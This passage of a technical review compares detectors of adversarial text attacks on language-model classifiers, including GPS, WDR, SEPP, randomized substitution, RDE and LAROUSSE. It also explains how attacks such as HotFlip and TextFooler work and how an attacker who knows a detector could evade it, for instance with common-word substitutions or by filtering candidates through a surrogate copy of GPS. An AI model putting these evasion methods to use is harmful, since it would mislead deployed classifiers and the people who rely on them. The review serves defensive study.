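Cosine did better with more training data. On the Wikipedia pairs, the BiLSTM reached 71.1% after training on about 49,000 labelled examples, and 80.8% when it first trained on another 656,000 automatically labelled pairs. The bag of words stayed at about 56%, which is the score for answering "not a paraphrase" every time. Cosine between two embeddings can therefore reflect word order if training makes the embeddings encode it, though BERT still did better at 91.9%.

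Training on PAWS helped less when the test sentences came from a different source. Without any PAWS training, DIIN, a network that compares two sentences word by word, scored 46.0 out of 100 on the Wikipedia pairs, on a measure of precision and recall. Training on the Quora pairs raised the score to 70.5, and training on the Wikipedia pairs raised it to 92.9. A defender who trains a comparison model on one kind of text can expect it to do somewhat worse on another, as with Frias's separately written rewrites.

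Replacing cosine with another formula for comparing embeddings is not a reliable fix. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) tested nineteen formulas on seven datasets, including PAWS. For ten encoders whose embeddings vary in many directions, the best alternative improved the rank correlation with human labels by an average of only 0.001 over cosine. For nine encoders whose variation is concentrated in a few directions, the improvement was 0.055.

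All the pairs in PAWS have similar wording, so it includes close paraphrases and small edits that reverse the meaning, but no full restatements. A test for a deployed detector needs those too, because they are the harmless texts that a similarity threshold is most likely to flag.

### Scores of edited examples

More recent measurements show that an edit can preserve a problem's answer and still lower both scores more than a reversal does. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied prompts that contain worked examples for a language model to imitate. They edited the examples, made sure each still had a correct answer, and measured how the edits affected the model's performance on new questions.

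Not all of these "task-preserving" edits preserve meaning. On SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences, the edits reversed the sentiment and changed the label to match. For example, "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" became "I can't say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful", and the label changed from positive to negative.

The edits to Problemathic, a collection of mathematics problems, add irrelevant numbers without changing the answer. One problem starts with 4 marbles and adds 7 more. The edited version also gives their weight, 50 kg at first and 100 kg in total, but the number of marbles is still 11. The original passage has seven distinct words, counting numbers, and the edit adds nine others, so the Jaccard score is 7/16, or 0.44. The score for the film-review edit is 10/12, or 0.83.

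The averages for the full datasets follow the same order. The last two columns show which average would fall below a threshold of 0.80 or 0.90. ProverQA is a collection of logic problems. Qiu and colleagues added distracting facts to the problems and then shuffled the premises.

| Dataset | Effect on the answer | Average cosine | Average Jaccard | Below 0.80 | Below 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
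| SST-2 | Reversed | 0.919 | 0.872 | Neither | Jaccard |
| ProverQA, three levels | None | 0.954–0.965 | 0.934–0.943 | Neither | Neither |
| Problemathic, simple | None | 0.859 | 0.683 | Jaccard | Both |
| Problemathic, complex | None | 0.878 | 0.728 | Jaccard | Both |

Going by the averages, a cosine threshold of 0.90 or a Jaccard threshold of 0.80 would flag the mathematics problems, whose answers stayed the same, and pass the film reviews, whose sentiment changed. A cosine threshold of 0.80 would flag none of the datasets, and a Jaccard threshold of 0.90 would flag both the reviews and the mathematics problems.

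These averages don't give error rates, which depend on how the individual scores are spread. An average cosine of 0.919 could come from every edit scoring above 0.90, or from nearly 81% scoring just below 0.90 and the rest scoring 1. The datasets also differ in length and subject, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of reversing the meaning.

The cosines come from averaged embeddings from RoBERTa, a language model that wasn't trained specifically to compare sentences. It belongs to the group in which Parupudi found variation concentrated in a few directions. Cosines from such models tend to be high even for unrelated sentences, so a sentence encoder might give quite different averages. For sentence pairs with a cosine of about 0.8, which is near these thresholds, Tacheny found average human ratings of 0.70 to 0.76 out of 1 with three encoders, but only about 0.2 with two others.

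The scores are also a poor guide to how much an edit affects the victim model. When Qiu and colleagues replaced all 32 film-review examples with edited ones, the smallest Llama 2 model's accuracy on unedited reviews fell from 100% to 56.9%. The accuracy of the largest Qwen3.5 model they tested fell only from 100% to 99.4%, although the similarity between the original and edited examples was the same for both models.

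In another test, the researchers replaced some examples with edits that were less similar in form to the originals. Accuracy fell less than it did with edits that had higher similarity scores, as long as only a small share of the examples had changed. They suggest that a model is less able to discount a misleading example that looks like the one it replaced.

Ordinary paraphrases can score lower than any of the averages in the table. *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses MiniLM, a small sentence encoder, to compute cosines between questions and their rewrites by two language models. The scores were typically between 0.61 and 0.87 on two sets of questions, one about everyday situations and the other about medicine. On HellaSwag, which asks how a described scene continues, they were between 0.37 and 0.59.

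A threshold of 0.90 would therefore flag typical paraphrases from all three sets. At 0.80, the result for the first two sets depends on which model wrote the paraphrase, because Qwen3-8B's paraphrases in those sets consistently scored above 0.81. Either threshold would flag the HellaSwag paraphrases.

Some of the low scores may reflect bad paraphrases, such as ones where the rewriting model dropped an important detail. The paper uses cosine similarity and two measures of word overlap to check that the paraphrases keep the original meaning. It attributes the low HellaSwag scores to longer texts with more varied wording. Calculating a false positive rate from these scores would require human judgements of whether each pair has the same meaning.

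### Attacks and random changes at the same positions

An attack and a paraphrase can differ in both how many words they change and which replacements they use, so comparing them doesn't separate the two effects. *How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) controls for the number of changed words by comparing an attack with random replacements at the same positions.

The attack was a version of HotFlip, which uses the victim model's gradients to choose new tokens. A gradient estimates how much a small change to a token's embedding would increase the model's error. The program picked positions at random and, for each one, listed the 50 tokens with the largest estimated increase. It tried them all and kept the most damaging one if it did more damage than the existing token. The control text had a random token from the vocabulary wherever the attack had made a replacement.

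Chan and colleagues ran this on 300 Wikipedia passages with four versions of GPT-2 and two of Qwen2.5, all fairly small language models. They measured error by negative log-likelihood, which rises as the model assigns lower probability to the text's tokens. For the smallest GPT-2, the error was 3.92 on the original passages. With up to 30% of tokens replaced, it rose to 8.52 for random replacements and 11.03 for the attack. With up to 5% replaced, it was 4.81 for random replacements and 5.38 for the attack.

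The attack produced a higher average error than the random control in all six models at both rates, as expected, since HotFlip chooses its tokens to increase this error. The attack also changed the models' generated text more than the random control did. For the smallest GPT-2 at the 30% rate, the edit distance between the continuations of the original and altered passages, divided by the length of the longer continuation, was 0.64 after the attack and 0.57 after the random changes.

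Jaccard similarity would hardly distinguish harmless rewrites from harmful edits that replace the same share of tokens. If all the tokens in a passage are distinct and every replacement is new to it, replacing 5% gives a score of 0.95/1.05, or 0.905, for either kind of change. Replacing 30% gives 0.7/1.3, or 0.54.

The attack moved the model's internal representations further than the random changes did, but Chan and colleagues show this only for the smallest GPT-2 at the 30% rate, and only in a chart. One of their two measures estimates how many independent directions the token vectors vary in, and this number rose more under attack. Neither measure is cosine similarity between text embeddings.

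The other measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), was lower under attack, which indicates a larger change. To compute it, one collects the vectors for all tokens at one layer of the model into a matrix A for the original text and a matrix B for the altered one, then subtracts the average vector from each. Then

CKA = ‖AᵀB‖² / (‖AᵀA‖ ‖BᵀB‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA is high if tokens that had similar vectors in the original text still have similar vectors in the altered one. It depends on the relations between the tokens, so it can behave very differently from cosine. If an edit rotated every vector by 90 degrees in the same way, each vector would have a cosine of 0 with its original, but CKA would still be 1.

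The lower CKA shows that the choice of tokens affected GPT-2's internal states, not just how many tokens changed and where. It doesn't establish that a sentence encoder would give the attacked text a lower cosine similarity than the randomly altered text.

Random tokens are also a poor stand-in for harmless rewrites, because few people replace a third of their words with arbitrary tokens. When Chan and colleagues replaced words with synonyms at the 30% rate, GPT-2's error was 5.43, compared with 8.57 in their separate test of random tokens. CKA is harder to compare for synonyms, because a synonym may split into a different number of tokens and misalign all the later ones. The experiment isolates the effect of choosing replacements to do damage, but it does not measure the false positive rate for ordinary edits.

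## Do detectors that measure sensitivity do better?

*Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, which Bryan Tuck and Rakesh Verma presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, describes a detector that needs no reference text. GPS masks words in the incoming text one at a time and uses cosine to measure how far the text's embedding moves. The score therefore reflects how sensitive the embedding is to small changes rather than how similar two texts are.

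An attack program usually stops as soon as the victim model changes its answer, which leaves the text just past the boundary between two answers. Tuck and Verma therefore expected the embeddings of such texts to be unstable. GPS takes the embeddings from the victim model itself, so it doesn't depend on a separate sentence encoder that may be insensitive to whatever misled the victim.

### How GPS works

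Suppose an attacker changes "The film was severely awful" to "The film was severely terrible". GPS receives only the second sentence. It first computes a reference embedding e by averaging the vectors that the victim model's last layer produces for the sentence's tokens.

It then ranks the words by their importance to the victim's decision. Of the four ranking methods that Tuck and Verma compared in their main tests, the most accurate uses gradients. The importance of word k is

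αₖ = Σⱼ ‖∇ⱼ ℓ‖

where the sum runs over the word's tokens, ∇ⱼ is the gradient with respect to token j's input embedding, and ℓ is the victim's loss for the label it predicted. A high value means that a small change to the word's embedding would have a large effect on the loss.

Next, GPS replaces each of the 20 most important words, one at a time, with the victim's mask token. If ẽₖ is the embedding with word k masked, the masking sensitivity is

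sₖ = 1 − cos(e, ẽₖ)

In the example, which masks only three words, the sensitivity is 0.010 for "film", 0.012 for "severely" and 0.028 for "terrible". Masking "awful" in the original sentence gives 0.014.

Finally, GPS lists the importance and sensitivity of each word in the order of the text, with zeros for the words it didn't mask. A BiLSTM trained on labelled attacks and harmless texts uses this list to classify the text. Masking 20 words takes 21 embeddings and one gradient calculation. Masking five words gave over 98% of the performance of masking 50.

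The defender needs access to the victim model's internal values to compute the gradients. Tuck and Verma suggest using a substitute model's gradients when the defender lacks this access.

### Detection results

Tuck and Verma tested GPS on film reviews from IMDB, business reviews from Yelp and news articles from AG News, which a classifier sorts into four topics. The victim models were versions of RoBERTa and DeBERTa. They were attacked with TextFooler and BERT-Attack, which replace whole words, and DeepWordBug, which misspells them. This gives 18 combinations of dataset, victim model and attack.

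The average masking sensitivity was 0.014 for harmless texts and 0.028 for attacks. These cosine distances correspond to angles of about 9.6 and 13.6 degrees, so masking turned the embedding about 1.4 times as far for attacks. Attacks had higher sensitivity than harmless texts in 88.9% of the experiments.

They compared GPS with two other detectors. TextShield feeds several gradient-based measures of word importance to a group of neural networks. The sharpness detector looks for the small change to the input that raises the victim's loss the most, and measures the increase. The table gives accuracy, the share of test texts that each detector classified correctly, averaged over the three datasets and two victims.

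| Attack | GPS with gradients | GPS with random words | TextShield | Sharpness detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | 83.2% | 71.0% | 81.0% | 85.1% |
| TextFooler | 89.4% | 78.3% | 86.1% | 87.0% |
| DeepWordBug | 92.9% | 83.4% | 85.4% | 84.9% |

GPS was the most accurate detector on TextFooler and DeepWordBug, and the sharpness detector was the most accurate on BERT-Attack. The paper's headline figure of over 85% accuracy holds on average, but GPS scored below 85% in five of the six BERT-Attack tests, with a low of 75.5% for DeBERTa on film reviews. The comparison with TextShield is somewhat uncertain because Tuck and Verma had to rebuild that detector from its published description.

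### Why random words work almost as well

Sensitivity also doubled, from 0.013 to 0.026, when GPS masked randomly chosen words. This is hard to explain if only the words the attacker changed are unusually sensitive.

Suppose an attack changes a tenth of the words in a long review. A random sample of 20 words will include about two changed words. If the other 18 have the normal sensitivity of 0.013, the two changed words need a sensitivity of 0.143, eleven times the normal value, to bring the sample's average to 0.026. Choosing words by gradient should include more of the changed words and raise the average much further, but the average with that method was only 0.028.

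The instability therefore seems to extend to words that the attacker left alone. Tuck and Verma similarly describe the instability as a property of the attacked text that doesn't depend on the ranking method. They also claim that changed words are disproportionately sensitive, but these averages can't establish that because they combine changed and unchanged words.

A likely explanation is that the victim model has low confidence in its classification of the text as a whole. A review classifier tends to embed positive and negative reviews in different regions. If a text lies between those regions, masking almost any word could move its embedding towards one of them.

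If the victim's uncertainty is the cause, it could also explain why GPS is more accurate with gradients than with random words, even though sensitivity nearly doubles with both. With gradients, the BiLSTM receives importance scores as well as sensitivities, but with random words every masked word has an importance of 1, which adds no information.

For a victim with two possible labels, let p be its confidence in the predicted label and m the difference between its scores for the two labels. The gradient of the loss is then

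∇ℓ = −(1 − p) ∇m

In *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote* (Wang, Xiong and He, 2021), an attack on a news article took a classifier from 99.0% confidence in the right label to 54.2% in a wrong one. With two labels, this change would raise the factor 1 − p from 0.01 to 0.46, making the importance scores 46 times as large if ∇m stayed the same. The BiLSTM may therefore detect many attacks from the victim classifier's low confidence. Tuck and Verma don't report results for the gradients or the confidence alone, so it's unclear how much the cosine distances add.

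Finding the changed words helps in some cases. For BERT-Attack and TextFooler, the ranking methods that placed changed words nearer the top also tended to detect attacks more accurately, with rank correlations of 0.66 and 0.52. For DeepWordBug, the correlation was −0.10. Masking random words was enough to reach about 93% accuracy on misspelled film reviews.

### Transfer to attacks outside the training data

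To test whether detectors work on new attacks, Tuck and Verma trained each detector on one attack, using Yelp and IMDB reviews, and tested it on another. They report F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged texts that are attacks) and the true positive rate.

| Trained on | Tested on | GPS | TextShield | Sharpness detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | DeepWordBug | 0.915 | 0.799 | 0.836 |
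| DeepWordBug | TextFooler | 0.875 | 0.816 | 0.829 |
| TextFooler | BERT-Attack | 0.839 | 0.794 | 0.839 |
| BERT-Attack | TextFooler | 0.875 | 0.855 | 0.829 |
| DeepWordBug | BERT-Attack | 0.649 | 0.729 | 0.839 |
| BERT-Attack | DeepWordBug | 0.862 | 0.815 | 0.836 |

GPS matched or beat the others in five of the six tests. But when it was trained on misspellings and tested on BERT-Attack, its F1 fell to 0.649, slightly below the 0.667 that comes from flagging every text in a balanced test. A defender who has seen only misspelling attacks can't rely on GPS to detect substitutions of correctly spelled words.

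It transferred better between datasets. Training on Yelp and testing on IMDB gave a score of 0.878, and the reverse gave 0.855. Between victim models, the scores were 0.827 from RoBERTa to DeBERTa and 0.880 in the other direction.

### What the GPS tests leave open

The harmless texts in these tests were unedited, so the results show how well GPS separates attacks from original texts, not from texts that someone has corrected or paraphrased. Tuck and Verma don't report how GPS handles such harmless rewrites, which caused the most trouble for similarity thresholds.

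The GPS experiments also excluded attacks that failed to mislead the victim model. Failed attacks would have been a useful control because they contain the same kinds of replacements as successful ones. If GPS flagged both equally often, it would be detecting edits, but if it rarely flagged the failed attacks, it would be detecting texts that put the victim close to a wrong answer.

Harmless typos are another possible source of false alarms. A tokenizer may split a misspelled word into three tokens where the correct spelling has one, and GPS replaces all three with a single mask. With plain averaging, masking the misspelled word could move the embedding up to three times as far as masking the correctly spelled one, and make the cosine distance up to nine times as large. Surnames and drug names could have the same effect.

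Length also matters, since masking one word changes an average less in a long text than in a short one. Replacing words one for one barely changes the length, so length probably doesn't explain the doubling if the attacks and harmless texts come from the same originals. But Tuck and Verma don't describe matching the two groups by length, and they don't report false positive rates by length.

The tests used equal numbers of attacks and harmless texts, so high accuracy is less reassuring than it looks if attacks are rare in use. GPS with gradients averaged 88.5% accuracy across all 18 combinations. If it made both kinds of error at the same rate, it would catch 88.5% of attacks and flag 11.5% of harmless texts. With one attack per 1,000 texts, fewer than 1% of the texts it flagged would be attacks.

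The extended version of *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* gives enough detail to estimate a false positive rate for one variant. The variant ranks words by integrated gradients, which average the gradient over a series of steps towards the input. On news articles attacked by TextFooler, its most thorough setting caught 92.0% of attacks with a precision of 77.2%. In a balanced test, that implies a false positive rate of about 27%. (Ordinary gradients were more accurate on the same articles, at 88.7% compared with 82.3%, so their rate was probably lower.)

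Tuck and Verma also don't test GPS against an attacker who knows about it. Several older detectors use related signals, and some of them have been tested against attackers who knew about them.

### Detectors that use the victim's answers

FGWS, the 2021 method described earlier that replaces rare words with more common ones, works best against attacks that introduce unusual words.

In a 2022 comparison, Mosca and colleagues found that FGWS reached an F1 of 89.5% against PWWS, which takes synonyms from a dictionary. Against BAE, which uses words that BERT considers likely in context, its F1 fell to 65.6% on long film reviews and 29.4% on short ones.

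Their own detector uses Word-level Differential Reaction (WDR), which measures the change in the victim's answer when one word is hidden. If y* is the victim's original answer and f gives its raw score for each possible answer, then

WDR(xᵢ) = f(x without xᵢ)ᵧ* − the highest score for any other answer

A negative WDR means hiding the word changes the answer. After an attack changed the review to "the tough trash", the victim answered "positive". Without "tough", the score was −1.50 for positive and 2.14 for negative, so WDR was −3.64. In the original review, hiding "worst" gave a WDR of 3.43, and the victim still answered "negative".

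A classifier then uses the sorted list of WDR values to detect attacks. It reached an F1 of 92.1% on PWWS attacks against long film reviews, the setting it was trained for. On short reviews, its F1 ranged from 68.5% to 75.8%, depending on the attack and training data. Mosca and colleagues attribute the drop to unaltered words that matter as much as an attacker's replacement. In a review that says only "a terrible film", for example, hiding "terrible" removes the reviewer's entire opinion.

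A threshold that catches more attacks also flags more original texts. In one test, the default setting caught 95.2% of attacks and flagged 10.5% of original texts, while a more cautious setting caught 98.4% and flagged 17.7%. WDR also has to run the victim model once for every word, so a 227-word review, the average length in IMDB, takes 227 runs.

A defender can also run the input through other classifiers instead of editing it. *SEPP* (Nguyen-Son, Hidano and colleagues, 2021) compares the victim classifier's confidence in its predicted label with the confidence four other classifiers assign to the same label. In the paper's example, replacing "script" with "hand" and "ace" with "genius" made the victim label a negative review as positive with probability 0.68. The other classifiers assigned that label probabilities of 0.11 to 0.33.

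SEPP detected attacks on film reviews with 96.3% accuracy when the attacked model was a convolutional neural network (CNN). Nguyen-Son and colleagues then noticed that the attack program often reused the same replacements. On average, each replacement in their development set appeared in more than 1,500 training texts, so a detector could learn to recognise particular words instead of attacks in general.

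SEPP still scored 89.6% on attacks generated without repeated replacements, while a BERT-based detector that read the text directly fell from 92.7% to 50.9%, about chance. The smaller training set may explain part of the fall, since the second test had only 1,682 training texts, compared with 26,531 in the first. GPS is less exposed to the problem of repeated replacements because its BiLSTM receives numbers instead of words.

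SEPP's advantage depends on the other classifiers classifying the text correctly. In the second test, a simple average of the five classifiers' predictions was almost as good, at 89.1%. An attacker could also search for a text that all of them misclassify, which Nguyen-Son and colleagues didn't test.

Wang and colleagues' method makes 25 copies of the input and replaces 60% of the words in each with randomly chosen synonyms, or 80% for long film reviews. It leaves the most common words unchanged. It then adds up the victim model's scores for the copies and flags the input if the combined prediction differs from the original one.

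The synonyms can be poor. One copy of an attacked news article says that a security flaw "blue users at risk" instead of "puts users at risk", but the combined answer was still correct. Random substitution tends to break up the particular set of replacements that an attack depends on, while a harmless text usually contains enough other evidence for the right answer.

Against BERT on long film reviews, the method had an average F1 of 96.5% over five attacks, compared with 91.8% for FGWS.

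### Distance from the training data

Yoo, Jang and colleagues took another approach in 2022. Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, flag texts whose embeddings look unusual compared with the victim's training data. Their method, robust density estimation (RDE), assumes that the embeddings in each class follow a multivariate normal distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. For an embedding z, it computes

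(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

This squared distance gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training texts vary little. A large value means the embedding is unlikely under the distribution. RDE reduces the embeddings to 100 dimensions and discards outliers before estimating μ and Σ.

RDE needs ordinary training texts but no examples of attacks. On film reviews attacked by TextFooler, with BERT as the victim, it caught 96.6% of attacks at a false positive rate of 10%, compared with 84.6% for FGWS. On single-sentence reviews, it caught only 66.1% of TextFooler attacks and 48.0% of BAE attacks. As in the GPS study, the main tests excluded failed attacks.

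*Toward Stronger Textual Attack Detectors* (Colombo, Picot and colleagues, 2023) replaces this distance with halfspace-mass depth. Its detector, LAROUSSE, repeatedly cuts the embedding space in two and records the share of training texts on the same side as the input. The average share is high for a text in the middle of the training data and low for one at the edge.

For example, suppose the training texts lie at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a line, with cuts halfway between neighbours. For the four cuts in order, an input at 3 is on the same side as 4/5, 3/5, 3/5 and 4/5 of the training texts, an average of 0.70. An input at 6 is on the same side as 4/5, 3/5, 2/5 and 1/5 of them, an average of 0.50.

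LAROUSSE doesn't assume a normal distribution. Colombo and colleagues report that it detected attacks better than earlier methods in a benchmark with nine attacks, three datasets and two victim models.

### When the attacker can test the detector

Wang and colleagues let the attack programs query both the detector and the victim, a CNN that classified news articles. The table shows the CNN's accuracy after each detector had corrected the inputs it flagged, not the detection rate. PSO, like GeneticAttack, improves a group of candidate texts over many rounds, and HLA uses only the victim's predicted labels.

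| Attack | FGWS, attacker unaware | FGWS, attacker queries it | Random synonyms, attacker unaware | Random synonyms, attacker queries it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeneticAttack | 76.2% | 48.3% | 84.1% | 83.3% |
| PWWS | 75.8% | 45.4% | 85.1% | 81.4% |
| PSO | 76.2% | 42.7% | 86.8% | 84.8% |
| TextFooler | 77.5% | 50.7% | 86.0% | 85.0% |
| HLA | 80.0% | 50.9% | 88.1% | 89.4% |

FGWS lost most of its benefit, since the victim model scored between 35% and 44% without a detector in the same test. An attacker can evade FGWS by choosing common words, which it doesn't replace. Random substitution lost at most 3.7 percentage points.

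Wang and colleagues suggest that the randomness makes the attacker's search harder, because the same candidate can get different answers on different tries. An attacker could submit each candidate several times and keep only those that usually pass. Wang and colleagues don't report testing this, and their results cover one dataset and one small victim model, so the method's resistance to a determined attacker remains uncertain.

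Yoo and colleagues tested RDE against an attacker who knows how the detector works but can't see the victim's parameters. The attack keeps editing after the victim's answer changes, until the text looks more typical of the wrong class. The next table gives AUROC as a percentage on film reviews. The adjusted RDE column gives results after they briefly retrained the victim on 80 ordinary attacks.

| Attack and victim | RDE, ordinary attack | RDE, stronger attack | Adjusted RDE, stronger attack | FGWS, ordinary attack | FGWS, stronger attack |
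|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, BERT | 97.7 | 94.7 | 95.6 | 87.1 | 87.9 |
| TextFooler, RoBERTa | 98.6 | 92.9 | 94.5 | 88.0 | 90.5 |
| PWWS, BERT | 95.2 | 92.4 | 94.2 | 90.8 | 92.2 |
| PWWS, RoBERTa | 97.2 | 92.0 | 94.5 | 93.6 | 95.3 |

The stronger attack lowered RDE's AUROC by 3 to 6 points but made the texts slightly easier for FGWS to detect, probably because the attack had to change more words. To evade both detectors, an attacker would need to use common words and keep the text's embedding typical. A combination might therefore be harder to evade than either detector alone, but neither study tests one.

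Yoo and colleagues don't report how many attacks the defender would catch at a low false positive rate in this test, and a fall of a few points in AUROC doesn't show it. They also say an attacker with full access to the model can easily evade RDE by optimising against its score. The resulting texts contained more grammatical errors and were less similar to their originals, so a human reader or another kind of detector might notice them.

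Colombo and colleagues argue that LAROUSSE is protected from gradient-based attacks because its score isn't differentiable. Attacks that only query the detector could still work. TextFooler and PWWS already query the victim model, and they could use a detector's decisions in the same way.

GPS may be vulnerable to the strategy that weakened RDE. If much of its signal comes from the victim model's low confidence, an attacker could keep editing the text until the model gave a wrong answer with high confidence. An attacker without access to the defender's system could train a copy of GPS on a similar model and discard the candidates that the copy flags. The transfer results between RoBERTa and DeBERTa suggest that such a copy would often classify texts the same way as the original detector.
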